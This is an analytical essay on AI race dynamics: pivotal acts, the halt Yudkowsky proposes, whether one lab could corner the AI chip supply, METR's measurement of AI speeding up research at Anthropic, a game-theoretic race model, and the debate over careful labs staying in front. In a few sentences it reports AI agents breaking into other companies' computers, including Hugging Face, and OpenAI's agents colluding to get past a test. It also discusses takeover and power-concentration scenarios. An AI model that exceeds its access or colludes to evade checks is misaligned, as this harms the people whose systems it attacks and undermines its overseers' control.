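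Critch thought that merely planning a pivotal act to end the race would do harm, and could make the race more dangerous for years before anyone acted. The lab would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and other organizations would not want to work with it. New employees who doubted the plan would seem disloyal. If the lab did get ahead, it would feel pressure to act quickly, before competitors could defend themselves or shut it down. When employees left, competitors would hear about the plan, fear for their property and even their safety, and take more risks to get ahead.

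He agreed with much of the reasoning behind pivotal acts, including that AGI could cause human extinction and that if the world let other projects continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe AI. But he did not think this meant the leading lab had to stop them itself. He thought the lab would probably develop other surprising abilities before it reached AGI, and could show them to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. Those people could then help regulate the technology.

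Critch even wanted humanity to be able to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as if an AI escaped onto the internet or a country developed AGI recklessly. This could be done, for example, with non-nuclear weapons that disable electronics. But he objected to AI labs planning and building such weapons. In his June 2022 follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggested that many people and institutions could change the world's direction through many separate acts, which would take more coordination but less extreme risk.

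Several readers who replied to Critch's first essay accepted that pivotal acts had these drawbacks but doubted his alternative. One thought that supporters of such acts were just more pessimistic about persuading global institutions, not making a mistake in logic. Saying that stopping dangerous AI was the UN's job didn't help them if they couldn't get the UN to care. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the reader wrote. Another thought that a group with less technical ability would need more political ability, and vice versa.

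A third reader asked why a lab with a safe AI would need to shut anyone down, when the AI could deter attacks, help countries cooperate, or defend people directly, for instance by developing vaccines against engineered viruses. The reader then conceded Yudkowsky's starting point, that safety takes time and money, so a more reckless project might overtake the careful one.

Events have since weakened the pessimists' case without refuting it. In September 2026, the heads of AI companies addressed the UN Security Council. That same month, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight, and the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Outsiders can evidently come to care, but none of these steps required any lab to stop training. They also followed break-ins by agents into other companies' computers, which were not the kind of demonstration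 Critch recommended.

### The halt Yudkowsky wants now

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had allowed that restraint might work if progress stopped everywhere. By March 2023 he was calling for that in a *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that if the United States went first, China would have to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. Some of his hope came from people outside the AI industry who, when they learned that AGI might cause extinction, thought that perhaps nobody should build it.

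The essay became notorious for another passage, in which he wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center with an airstrike, even at the risk of war. He still accepted the destruction of GPUs, but governments would carry it out to enforce a rule that also bound their own labs. This is much closer to the emergency power that Critch supported than to anything a company might do for itself.

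Many other people in AI safety changed their minds at about the same time. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) recalls that until about 2023 most of them thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for the race to continue. After ChatGPT made the public aware of AI, they put more effort into a pause. Alexander thinks they have now gone too far and should keep a fallback plan. In that plan, the careful labs get ahead, pause together, and do safety research until the others are about to catch up. This is a much gentler use of a lead than the "Eliezer plan", since nobody loses any chips. But Alexander himself calls it dangerous, and the pause could last only as long as the careful labs' lead, perhaps two months or six.

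Yudkowsky had put his hopes in governments. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to extinction risk that he cowrote, argued that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert catastrophe. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published that September, he and Nate Soares suggested that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also ban publishing research on more efficient ways to build AI. In one of the book's online supplements, *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, they reported that some officials in Washington agreed with them but could not solve the problem unless far more officials joined in, in the United States and abroad.

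Yudkowsky and his colleagues were still campaigning in September 2026. In a post marking the book's first anniversary, they gave away 1,000 electronic copies and wrote that they needed "all hands on deck". They also noted that Brad Sherman, a member of Congress, had held up the book in the chamber in January.

This policy has far more in common with the international agency that Altman reportedly favors than with the path he named after Yudkowsky. Both rely on governments, inspectors and limits that apply to every developer. But Altman's agency would apparently let labs continue their research under inspection, while Yudkowsky would stop them before they reached superintelligence. The actual IAEA helps countries build nuclear reactors while watching for bombs, but Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence has no safe equivalent of a reactor.

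### The dig at Anthropic

There is little evidence that OpenAI employees took the name as a dig at Anthropic. Xinzhiyuan attributes the claim to a single person familiar with the matter. Long writes that some employees heard implicit criticism of Anthropic because Yudkowsky has ties to key people there. According to the introduction to Long's article, Altman himself hinted at a connection between the plan and Anthropic, but no known quotation supports this. Altman may have used the name only because the idea is so closely associated with Yudkowsky.

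Neither outlet says what the ties are, but several are public. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype cofounder and longtime donor to MIRI, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, used to work at MIRI. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined the company in 2025. He had earlier helped run Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave MIRI millions of dollars.

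Yudkowsky has links to Anthropic's competitors too. He helped introduce DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, and in 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky wants all of these companies to stop building frontier models, and none of them has done so.

Anthropic's own positions are a more substantial reason the name might have sounded like a reference to the company. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei also proposed that a coalition of democracies get ahead in AI, partly by blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips. To an unfriendly listener, this could sound like the "Eliezer plan" with countries in place of a company. But Amodei wanted the coalition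 to share AI's benefits with more and more of the world, and he did not propose taking chips away from OpenAI or Google.

The intense rivalry between the two companies probably made staff quicker to hear an insult. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) credited the rivalry with helping to bring on the generative AI boom.

Anthropic says it opposes the outcome Altman described. In January 2026 Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI companies themselves could use the technology to seize power, though he thought some governments were a greater danger. The constitution Anthropic published the same month, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. This safeguard is limited because Anthropic can rewrite the constitution and train a new model, and because Claude might not recognize a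 long series of lawful chip purchases as an illegitimate grab for power.

Anthropic's proposals to the government are better evidence of its intentions, because a company that intended to win alone would have little reason to make them. The bill it drafted would let the Commerce Department halt training at AI labs, including Anthropic. On October 19, the day The Information published its article, Anthropic updated its safety roadmap, promising a policy framework for the pace of AI research by January 15, 2027. According to Huxiu, the company was worried that AI could improve faster than safety measures once it automates AI research.

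## Whether one company could cut its rivals off from chips

To win the race in the way Altman called terrible, a company would have to reach RSI first and widen its lead. It would then have to turn the lead into money, buy most of the world's AI chips, and keep buying until its rivals could not recover. In late 2026 there was fairly good evidence that AI had begun to speed up research at one lab, Anthropic. But Anthropic would have needed more than five times its revenue to buy that many chips, and Google, one of its strongest rivals, designs its own.

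### How much AI is speeding up AI research

A small team from METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The team examined internal results for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

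The estimate is rough, ranging from a 1.1 to 2.9 times speed-up depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 times when METR included other labs' models. Progress may also be slower on work without clear right answers. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

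The acceleration is easy to miss from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that it is clear only when one counts Anthropic's unreleased models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A rival or government that watched only product releases might learn of a decisive lead too late.

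Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

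On November 10 Anthropic stated in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based the statement on what it expected from future models rather than "what we have observed from current models". A company about to sell shares has a reason to advertise fast progress, but Anthropic had downplayed the same figure three months earlier.

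Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. In an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, because the overall pace may not change if AI does more of the work while the remaining problems get harder.

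A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger boost to individual researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment. A model's abilities depend on its training compute and on how efficiently the developer uses it. If compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers find these improvements by thinking of ideas and using compute to test them. In a simple model, both inputs matter equally:

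research output = √(labor × compute for experiments)

Raising output two- to threefold without extra compute therefore takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra guesses that the current figure is about ten, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If the gains keep compounding, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. In Cotra's model, a shortage of compute for experiments could slow progress.

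### How long a lead would last

Suppose the leading lab is six months ahead when AI doubles that lab's pace of progress. Over the next six months, the leader makes progress that used to take a year, while the follower makes six months of progress and arrives where the leader started. The gap in ability has doubled. But if AI now doubles the follower's pace too, the follower can reach the leader's current level in six months. As long as it can repeat what the leader did, it stays six months behind in time, however large the gap in ability becomes.

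The leader would therefore have about six months to stop the follower from repeating the leader's steps, for example by taking away its chips. Six months is a short time in the chip industry, though a much more capable AI might find faster ways to act.

The leader would also need money. To earn a lot quickly, it would probably have to sell access to its models, which rivals could then use in their own research. Rivals could also train cheaper models on the models' answers, which is called distillation. Altman said in July 2026 that distillation was not among his ten biggest worries, according to Long's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. He expected OpenAI to earn modest profits on trillions of dollars of revenue from running models for customers, which would pay for training. A lab that wanted to shut everyone else out would have more reason to worry about distillation. It could keep its best model private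 and use it to trade shares or design products, but it would then have to build whole businesses before its lead ran out.

AI revenue has still grown very fast. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year.

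Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is a pace of $68 billion a year. But its growth slowed that quarter, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and the $5 billion it spent on short-term compute turned an operating profit into a loss. A lab that has to rent compute at short notice does not have enough for itself, so it is far from being able to control the supply of every other lab.

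### Who makes the chips and owns the data centers

A few companies dominate each stage of the supply chain.

| Stage | Main companies |
|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia and AMD; Google and Amazon, mainly for their own data centers; Huawei in China |
| Manufacturing them | TSMC in Taiwan, with Samsung and China's SMIC far behind |
| Making the fast memory they need | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
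| Building the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips | ASML in the Netherlands |
| Owning the data centers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and specialists such as CoreWeave |

TSMC needs two or three years to build a factory, so it plans its capacity around what its largest customers expect to order. Those customers often reserve production long in advance, and some pay part of the price up front. Memory makers have similar arrangements. If a company decided today to buy nearly all of next year's AI chips, other companies would already have reserved most of them. It would have to wait for those contracts to run out or pay the holders to give up their reservations.

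OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented their computing power. One of Anthropic's main suppliers is Google, a direct competitor, which agreed in October 2025 to give Anthropic access to as many as a million Google chips. Rijo puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at $895.4 billion, up from about $800 billion in Anthropic's October 26 filing. These contracts secure a lot of future computing power, but they also oblige Anthropic to pay and don't give it the right to remove a data center's other customers.

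### What 90 percent of the supply would cost

Nvidia sold about $62 billion of data center equipment in the quarter that ended in January 2026, a pace of roughly $250 billion a year. Its sales have risen since, and other companies make AI chips too, so $400 billion is a cautious round figure for what the world spends on them in a year. To take 90 percent, Anthropic would have to pay:

0.9 × $400 billion = $360 billion a year

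$360 billion ÷ $68 billion = 5.3 times its annual revenue

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. If it spent all of this and a full year of revenue, and stopped paying salaries and its existing contracts, it could cover 55 percent of the first year's bill.

The real price would be higher because rivals would bid against Anthropic. If prices doubled, the chips would cost $720 billion. Anthropic would also need data centers if it wanted to use the chips rather than store them. Jensen Huang of Nvidia estimated in 2025 that a gigawatt of data center capacity cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. At that ratio, data centers with $360 billion of chips would cost $510 billion to $620 billion in total.

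If its growth continued, Anthropic could soon afford most of the chip supply. If its revenue grew tenfold in a year, it would reach $680 billion. If chip spending doubled over the same year, 90 percent of the supply would cost $720 billion before any bidding war. After another such year, Anthropic's revenue would be $6.8 trillion and the chips would cost $1.4 trillion. That revenue would equal more than a fifth of the American economy. This is hard to imagine unless AI had already transformed the economy, but a company that had achieved RSI might do that.

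Even a company with enough money to buy up new chips would leave its rivals with the chips they already had. The table assumes that the leader starts with 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and takes 90 percent of new supply, and that the world's total starts at 100 units and doubles every year. It ignores chips that wear out.

| | Leader | Everyone else | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
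| Start | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| After one year | 110 | 90 | 55% |
| After two years | 290 | 110 | 73% |
| After three years | 650 | 150 | 81% |

Even if the leader controlled almost all of the supply of new chips for three years, everyone else would still end up with nearly twice the computing power they started with. To "melt everyone else's GPUs" more completely, the leader would also have to buy or disable existing data centers.

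How much a chip shortage would slow a lab depends on whether people or AI do the research. In Cotra's model, a lab with a tenth of the leader's chips and equally productive staff would do research at about a third of the leader's rate (√0.1). Once AI does the work, labor needs chips too, and the rate falls to a tenth. Cutting off chips would therefore slow rivals most after RSI, when the leader could best afford it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that compute was "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, although better algorithms had recently done more to improve models.

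Better algorithms would partly make up for a shortage of chips. If algorithms kept improving at their recent pace, a lab with a tenth of the leader's chips could match the leader's present model in about two years, though it would still be far behind the leader by then. Catching up to that model would take longer if the leader kept its best methods secret.

A cheaper approach would be to buy up the supply of something that every advanced chip depends on, such as ASML's most advanced lithography machines. ASML sold about 50 of them in 2025 for roughly €12 billion, a small fraction of what the chips would cost. But TSMC would keep using the machines it already has, so rivals might not notice a shortage for years. ASML would also have to turn away TSMC, one of its largest customers. The Dutch government controls exports of the machines and could block the sale.

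### Google, China and the sellers

Google is the most obvious obstacle. It designs its own AI chips, owns its data centers and pays for them largely with money from its advertising and cloud businesses. In early 2026 it planned capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue. Google depends on TSMC and the memory makers, so a shortage could affect it too. But a lab trying to outbid Google for their capacity would face a company that can spend heavily for years without making a profit on AI. Google probably has the best chance of any company in the race to corner the supply itself, but it sells computing power to its rivals.

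China has a partly separate supply of chips. Huawei designs chips there and SMIC manufactures them, and no American lab could buy up their output without Beijing's consent. These chips are less advanced and harder to make in large numbers, so a shortage elsewhere would still hurt Chinese labs that rent foreign data centers. But the shortage would also encourage China to put more money into its own factories. American export controls already have some of this effect.

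Nvidia and TSMC would not want a single customer either. A company that bought 90 percent of their output could demand lower prices the following year, because they would have few other buyers. Nvidia has invested in several competing AI companies, which helps keep many customers in business. Suppliers could also limit how much each buyer gets, as they often do in a shortage. To overcome this, the leader might have to buy the suppliers or offer them so much money that they stopped worrying about the future.

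The Hunt brothers' attempt to corner the silver market is a useful precedent. Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt bought so much silver that the price rose from about $6 an ounce in early 1979 to nearly $50 in January 1980. High prices led people to sell old coins and silverware, and the exchanges restricted further purchases. The price collapsed within months, and the brothers could not pay their debts. Advanced chips would be easier to corner in one respect, because people don't have spare ones at home to sell and new factories take years to build. But the Hunts failed partly because the exchanges changed the rules, and governments could do the same for chips.

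### What governments could do

Antitrust law might protect rivals less than one would expect. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled on a claim that the timber company Weyerhaeuser had bid up the price of logs to drive a rival sawmill out of business. The Court held that the rival had to prove that Weyerhaeuser had paid so much for logs that it sold its own lumber at a loss, and that it was likely to recover those losses later. Under that rule, it could be hard to win a case against a lab that made money from every chip it bought. Exclusive contracts with chipmakers, or buying a chipmaker, would be easier to challenge, but the courts are slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025.

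The President could act faster. The Defense Production Act has let the government put some orders ahead of others and forbid people to hoard scarce materials, though Congress has to renew these powers periodically. In 2020 the Trump administration used the hoarding provision against people stockpiling medical masks. A similar order on chips could stop a company from filling warehouses with them, but it would be harder to apply to a company using every chip it bought. In that case the government could ration the supply or force the company to rent out some of its chips. The export controls that made Anthropic withdraw its best models in June show how quickly officials can act when they want to.

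An administration that cares most about beating China may not want to intervene, because it might see one dominant American lab as an advantage, especially if the lab cooperated with the military. It could also take control of the lab instead of restoring competition, which would still leave one institution in charge of advanced AI.

Foreign governments would have more reason to object. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any major power would try to stop another from gaining a decisive lead in AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang later became Meta's AI chief. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A threatened country could start by spying on a lab and secretly sabotaging its training runs. If that failed, it could attack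 the power supply or cooling of data centers and, as a last resort, bomb them. They think no country can expect to gain a monopoly unopposed, because each knows the others can do this.

The theory is about states, but Beijing would probably not treat an American company's AI monopoly as a purely private matter. Data centers are large, fragile and hard to hide, which helps make a threat to attack them credible. Knowing when to attack would be much harder. METR spent 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and still could not say with confidence whether progress had sped up by a tenth or nearly threefold. A foreign intelligence agency could easily miss real recursive self-improvement or attack because of a false alarm. A lab might also hide research more easily than a giant training run.

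Orders for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips would be far more visible. A company that tried to corner the market would therefore give its opponents fairly clear warning, which makes deterrence more plausible then than when the company first reaches RSI. But deterrence works by threatening sabotage or war. Even if it prevented a monopoly, the world would rely on several governments to judge each other's AI programs correctly during a crisis. Deterrence could also fail if the leader's AI became good enough to defend the data centers before anyone attacked.

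### Altman's preference for many AIs, and OpenAI's own chips

In his October podcast interview with John Collison, Altman said he "would much rather intuitively have a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" than one AI with a trillion IQ (reported in Parekh, 2026, *AI: OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future*). He argued that society, for all its flaws, is robust because many people collaborate and keep each other in check. He used to worry that AI would tend toward one centralized mind, but he now thinks teams of agents that check and compete with each other are a more promising direction, and he wants OpenAI to push for it.

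In Huxiu's Chinese translation of the interview, Altman also says the industry can't just offer people a basic income while a small group in a few square miles of San Francisco decides humanity's future. He therefore favors releasing models gradually and letting ordinary people use them.

These arguments count against one all-powerful system, but they do not show who would own the trillion AIs. If all the AIs ran on one company's chips, that company could change or switch off any of them. Agents also might not restrain each other, since OpenAI's agents worked together to get past a test before the attack on Hugging Face.

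Altman called the allocation of compute a big question for society but did not say how he would answer it. He told Collison that if two companies compete and one can spend $10,000 on compute for a task while the other can spend $100,000, the result is obvious. He also said that the gap between ordinary users of AI and the most advanced ones was growing, because the amount of compute that someone can usefully spend on one problem is rising exponentially. OpenAI spent about $10 million on its Navier–Stokes proof.

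Critics could argue that OpenAI's purchases are moving it toward the concentration Altman opposes. In October 2025 it signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 wafers of memory a month, by some estimates about 40 percent of world production. Memory prices rose sharply over the following months, which hurt buyers outside the AI industry. In November 2025 Altman said the company had committed about $1.4 trillion to data centers over eight years. In the Collison interview, he said OpenAI was designing its own chips, building its own data centers and planning to use robots in construction to get around supply bottlenecks.

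In March 2026 Altman gave up direct oversight of OpenAI's safety and security teams to concentrate on fundraising, supply chains and data centers, according to Palazzolo and Efrati in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model*. The change shows that he thought these most needed his own attention. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four months later, though the timing doesn't show that the change caused the attack.

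A lab could drive out weaker competitors without adopting the "Eliezer plan", even if it bought compute to use rather than to keep it from others. In the short run, a rival can't use a chip that OpenAI has reserved, whatever OpenAI's motive. OpenAI wants to serve hundreds of millions of people, and nothing public suggests that it buys chips to leave them idle. Its memory agreements were also letters of intent rather than firm orders. In the long run, more factories and new chip designs could even leave rivals with more compute.

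OpenAI does not yet have the money to go much further. According to Long, Altman recalled that when the company first approached cloud providers, chipmakers and energy suppliers about its plans, nearly all of them called it crazy. He added that in early 2025 OpenAI itself worried that its revenue might not keep up with its purchases. Revenue has since grown faster than almost anyone expected, but Peers wrote in *OpenAI's Never-Ending Soap Opera* that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, was still concerned in April 2026 about whether the company could support its server commitments.

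## OpenAI's one-year deadline and the pressure to keep racing

If OpenAI keeps to the schedule Altman gave his staff, it has until about October 2027 to choose which endgame to promote. The choice covers only the company's own actions, such as lobbying and public statements. Governments would still have to create any international agency, and rival labs would have to agree to any merger.

The deadline is soft. Long reports that OpenAI needs to decide within a year. Huxiu reports the same in the body of its article, but writes in the summary that Altman only hopes to settle the direction in that time. Nobody has reported who at OpenAI would make the choice, or what would happen if the year passed without a decision.

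A year is also a long time at the current pace. By October 2027, Trump's task force should have finished its first 120 days of work, and the labs' Standards Authority may be running. Ajeya Cotra's naive extrapolation, which she doesn't treat as a reliable forecast, reaches superintelligence in about the same period. If OpenAI takes the whole year, others may make much of the decision for it.

In the meantime, Altman says, OpenAI must not fall behind. One likely reason, according to Huxiu, is that when a model is late, users and software developers move to another company and investors notice. Another is that frontier research costs so much that a lab that falls behind may no longer be able to pay for safety work. Huxiu concludes that, by this logic, a lab has to compete for superintelligence now to be able to develop it safely later. Altman is not reported to have said this himself. Every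 other lab can reason the same way, so the argument leads to a race.

Altman promised the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI would slow down alone again if it needed to, which fits with this only if the slowdowns are short. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and Altman and Brockman later wrote that it came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin. They gave no figure. A slowdown of several months would be a much harder test of the promise, and Altman does not appear to have said how far behind OpenAI would be willing to fall.

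### Why competing labs cut back on safety

*Racing to the precipice*, a paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, uses a model of a race to show how labs that all fear a disaster can still make one likely. The lab with the highest capability minus safety (*c* − *s*) wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. The full model adds enmity (*e*), which is 0 if a lab doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers losing as bad as a disaster. If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and the other labs get 1 − *e*. If the AI is unsafe, every lab gets 0.

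Suppose lab A has a capability of 0.8 and lab B has 0.6, both know it, and *e* is 0.5. A would like to be careful and tries a safety level of 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.2. B can beat that score by setting its own safety just below 0.4. B's expected results are then:

overtake A: 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

stay behind: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

B does better by overtaking A, even though its AI would be more dangerous than A's. A therefore has to cut its safety to 0.4, the point at which B no longer gains by overtaking. To win, B would then have to cut its own safety to just below 0.2, and it would get about 0.2 whether it won (0.2 × 1) or lost (0.4 × 0.5). A wins the race, with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

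In general, the most safety the leader can maintain without falling behind is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the chance of disaster for two sizes of lead.

| A's lead | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 75% | 90% | 95% |

A large lead lets a lab be cautious, which is the best argument for having a careful lab in front. But trust between labs reduces the danger as much as a lead does. At a lead of 0.2, the danger disappears if the labs mind losing to each other only slightly. In this model, the bad relations between Altman and Amodei are a safety problem in their own right.

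More information makes the race more dangerous, which surprised the three researchers. Suppose each lab's capability could be anywhere from 0 to 1, with equal probability, and *e* is 1. If two labs know neither their own capability nor each other's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If they know both capabilities, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 percent. More competitors usually increase the danger too. With five labs that know nothing, the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

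An enforced rule changes the result. If both labs in the first example had to keep their safety at 0.9, A would still win, so it would give up nothing, and the chance of disaster would be 10 percent. A lab near the front can therefore refuse to slow down alone and sincerely want a rule that slows everyone, which is the most generous reading of what Altman told his staff. But B could win by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.7, so the rule would need inspectors.

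In the model, each lab makes only one choice, while real labs can pause, restart and react to each other. Customers and regulators cannot punish a careless lab. Only the winner's AI can do harm, although OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before any lab had won the race. Every lab also has the same values and can choose as much safety as it likes, so the model excludes labs that are reckless by nature or don't know how to make AI safe. Much of the argument over whether careful people should stay in the race is about such labs.

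### Whether a careful lab should stay in front

Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* is the best-known recent defense of staying in the AI race. It rejects a position he calls SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Under the definition quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if it expects others to continue, and employees who take it seriously should quit, including those who work on safety. A country that takes it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects China to continue.

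Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a worldwide pause. His fallback, Plan C, is for careful labs to use their lead to work on safety. He thinks Plan A will probably fail, so much of humanity's chance of a good outcome depends on Plan C. Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology for verifying a pause, while Plan C needs labs whose leaders and staff understand the alignment problem. If those people have all resigned by the time Plan A fails, the labs will have few people left who can carry out Plan C.

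Mowshowitz says Alexander's strongest point is the one about Plan C. But he thinks much of this work helps both plans, and he expects that reasonable forms of stopping unilaterally would help even Plan C, though he is unsure. He also starts from a different default, writing that someone who is helping to build a thing that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied on November 28 in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026). He wrote that he had considered Alexander a hero since he was a teenager. He compared Plan C to an openly domineering post by an American technology entrepreneur and argued that, despite their different tones, the two came to "basically the exact same thing". In his view, both hold that AI is dangerous, that we are the good people, and that we should therefore build it before the bad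 people do.

Buterin's main objection to Plan C draws on Alexander's own earlier writing. Alexander once urged people to rely on methods like logical argument, which works better for people who are right, rather than methods like violence, which works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks Plan C abandons that ideal, because moving faster helps a reckless lab as much as a careful one, and a lab cannot tell from the inside which kind it is. He suggests asking what would happen if every lab that considered itself careful adopted Plan C. They would all speed up, and the pause would depend on rivals recognizing one another as careful at the most tense moment of the race.

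Buterin claims only medium confidence in this, but the objection is strong. Alexander replies, in a passage quoted at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), that he too wants a bargain. He would like governments and companies to agree on a pause, or failing that, the most careful companies to agree on one among themselves. He accepts that bargaining may fail, but he rejects the idea that the better side should then surrender. He would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

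Pace replied with analogies of his own. In one, a militia is preparing to overthrow Mexico's government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterward. In another, a company that works on AI safety is "pivoting to building a doomsday device as well" because its people are more upstanding than its competitor's. Pace's examples fit better than the Ukraine analogy if the careful lab's own AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, because a superintelligence might kill the people who built it, whereas a Ukrainian victory would not endanger Ukraine.

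The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much a lab's care reduces the risk. If a careful lab's AI had a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster and a reckless lab's had 95 percent, leaving the race to the reckless lab would be a terrible mistake. If both figures were 95 percent, the careful lab would gain almost nothing by staying and would push its competitors to go faster. Nobody can estimate these numbers well. In the race model, quitting is the better choice when there are only two labs, because the remaining lab would have no rival and could be as safe as it liked. Alexander's case depends on there being other competitors, or on the remaining lab not caring about safety.

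In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues for an option between racing and surrender. A frontier lab would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capabilities research, and would move the staff to alignment and products. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a common definition, and could strengthen it later with other companies and countries. If nobody joined, the lab would resume training.

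Irving doubts that it would be easier to get a lab to promise to pause if others do, although many people find such a promise more natural. The lab would have to act on ambiguous evidence of its competitors' actions and intentions, which companies seldom do, whereas a pause that has already begun is at least easy to understand.

Irving's version would also reconcile Altman's September promise with his October remark, since a lab can end a limited pause before it falls far behind. OpenAI's own pauses did not test this idea, because the company stopped to repair its safeguards and resumed when it thought it had repaired them, and neither decision depended on its rivals. Plan C, as Buterin describes it, would also require OpenAI to be one of the careful labs, but Altman has not publicly promised to use a lead for a long safety pause.

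### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's two deadlines

Dario Amodei had asked everyone to slow down together in his September 12 essay, *We must pace the frontier*, which later featured in the subscribers' lawsuit. "Pacing the frontier" means coordinating to slow AI progress, as *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) explains, but not necessarily stopping it. In terms of the race model, Amodei wanted to raise the safety level of all the leading labs together so that none would fall behind.

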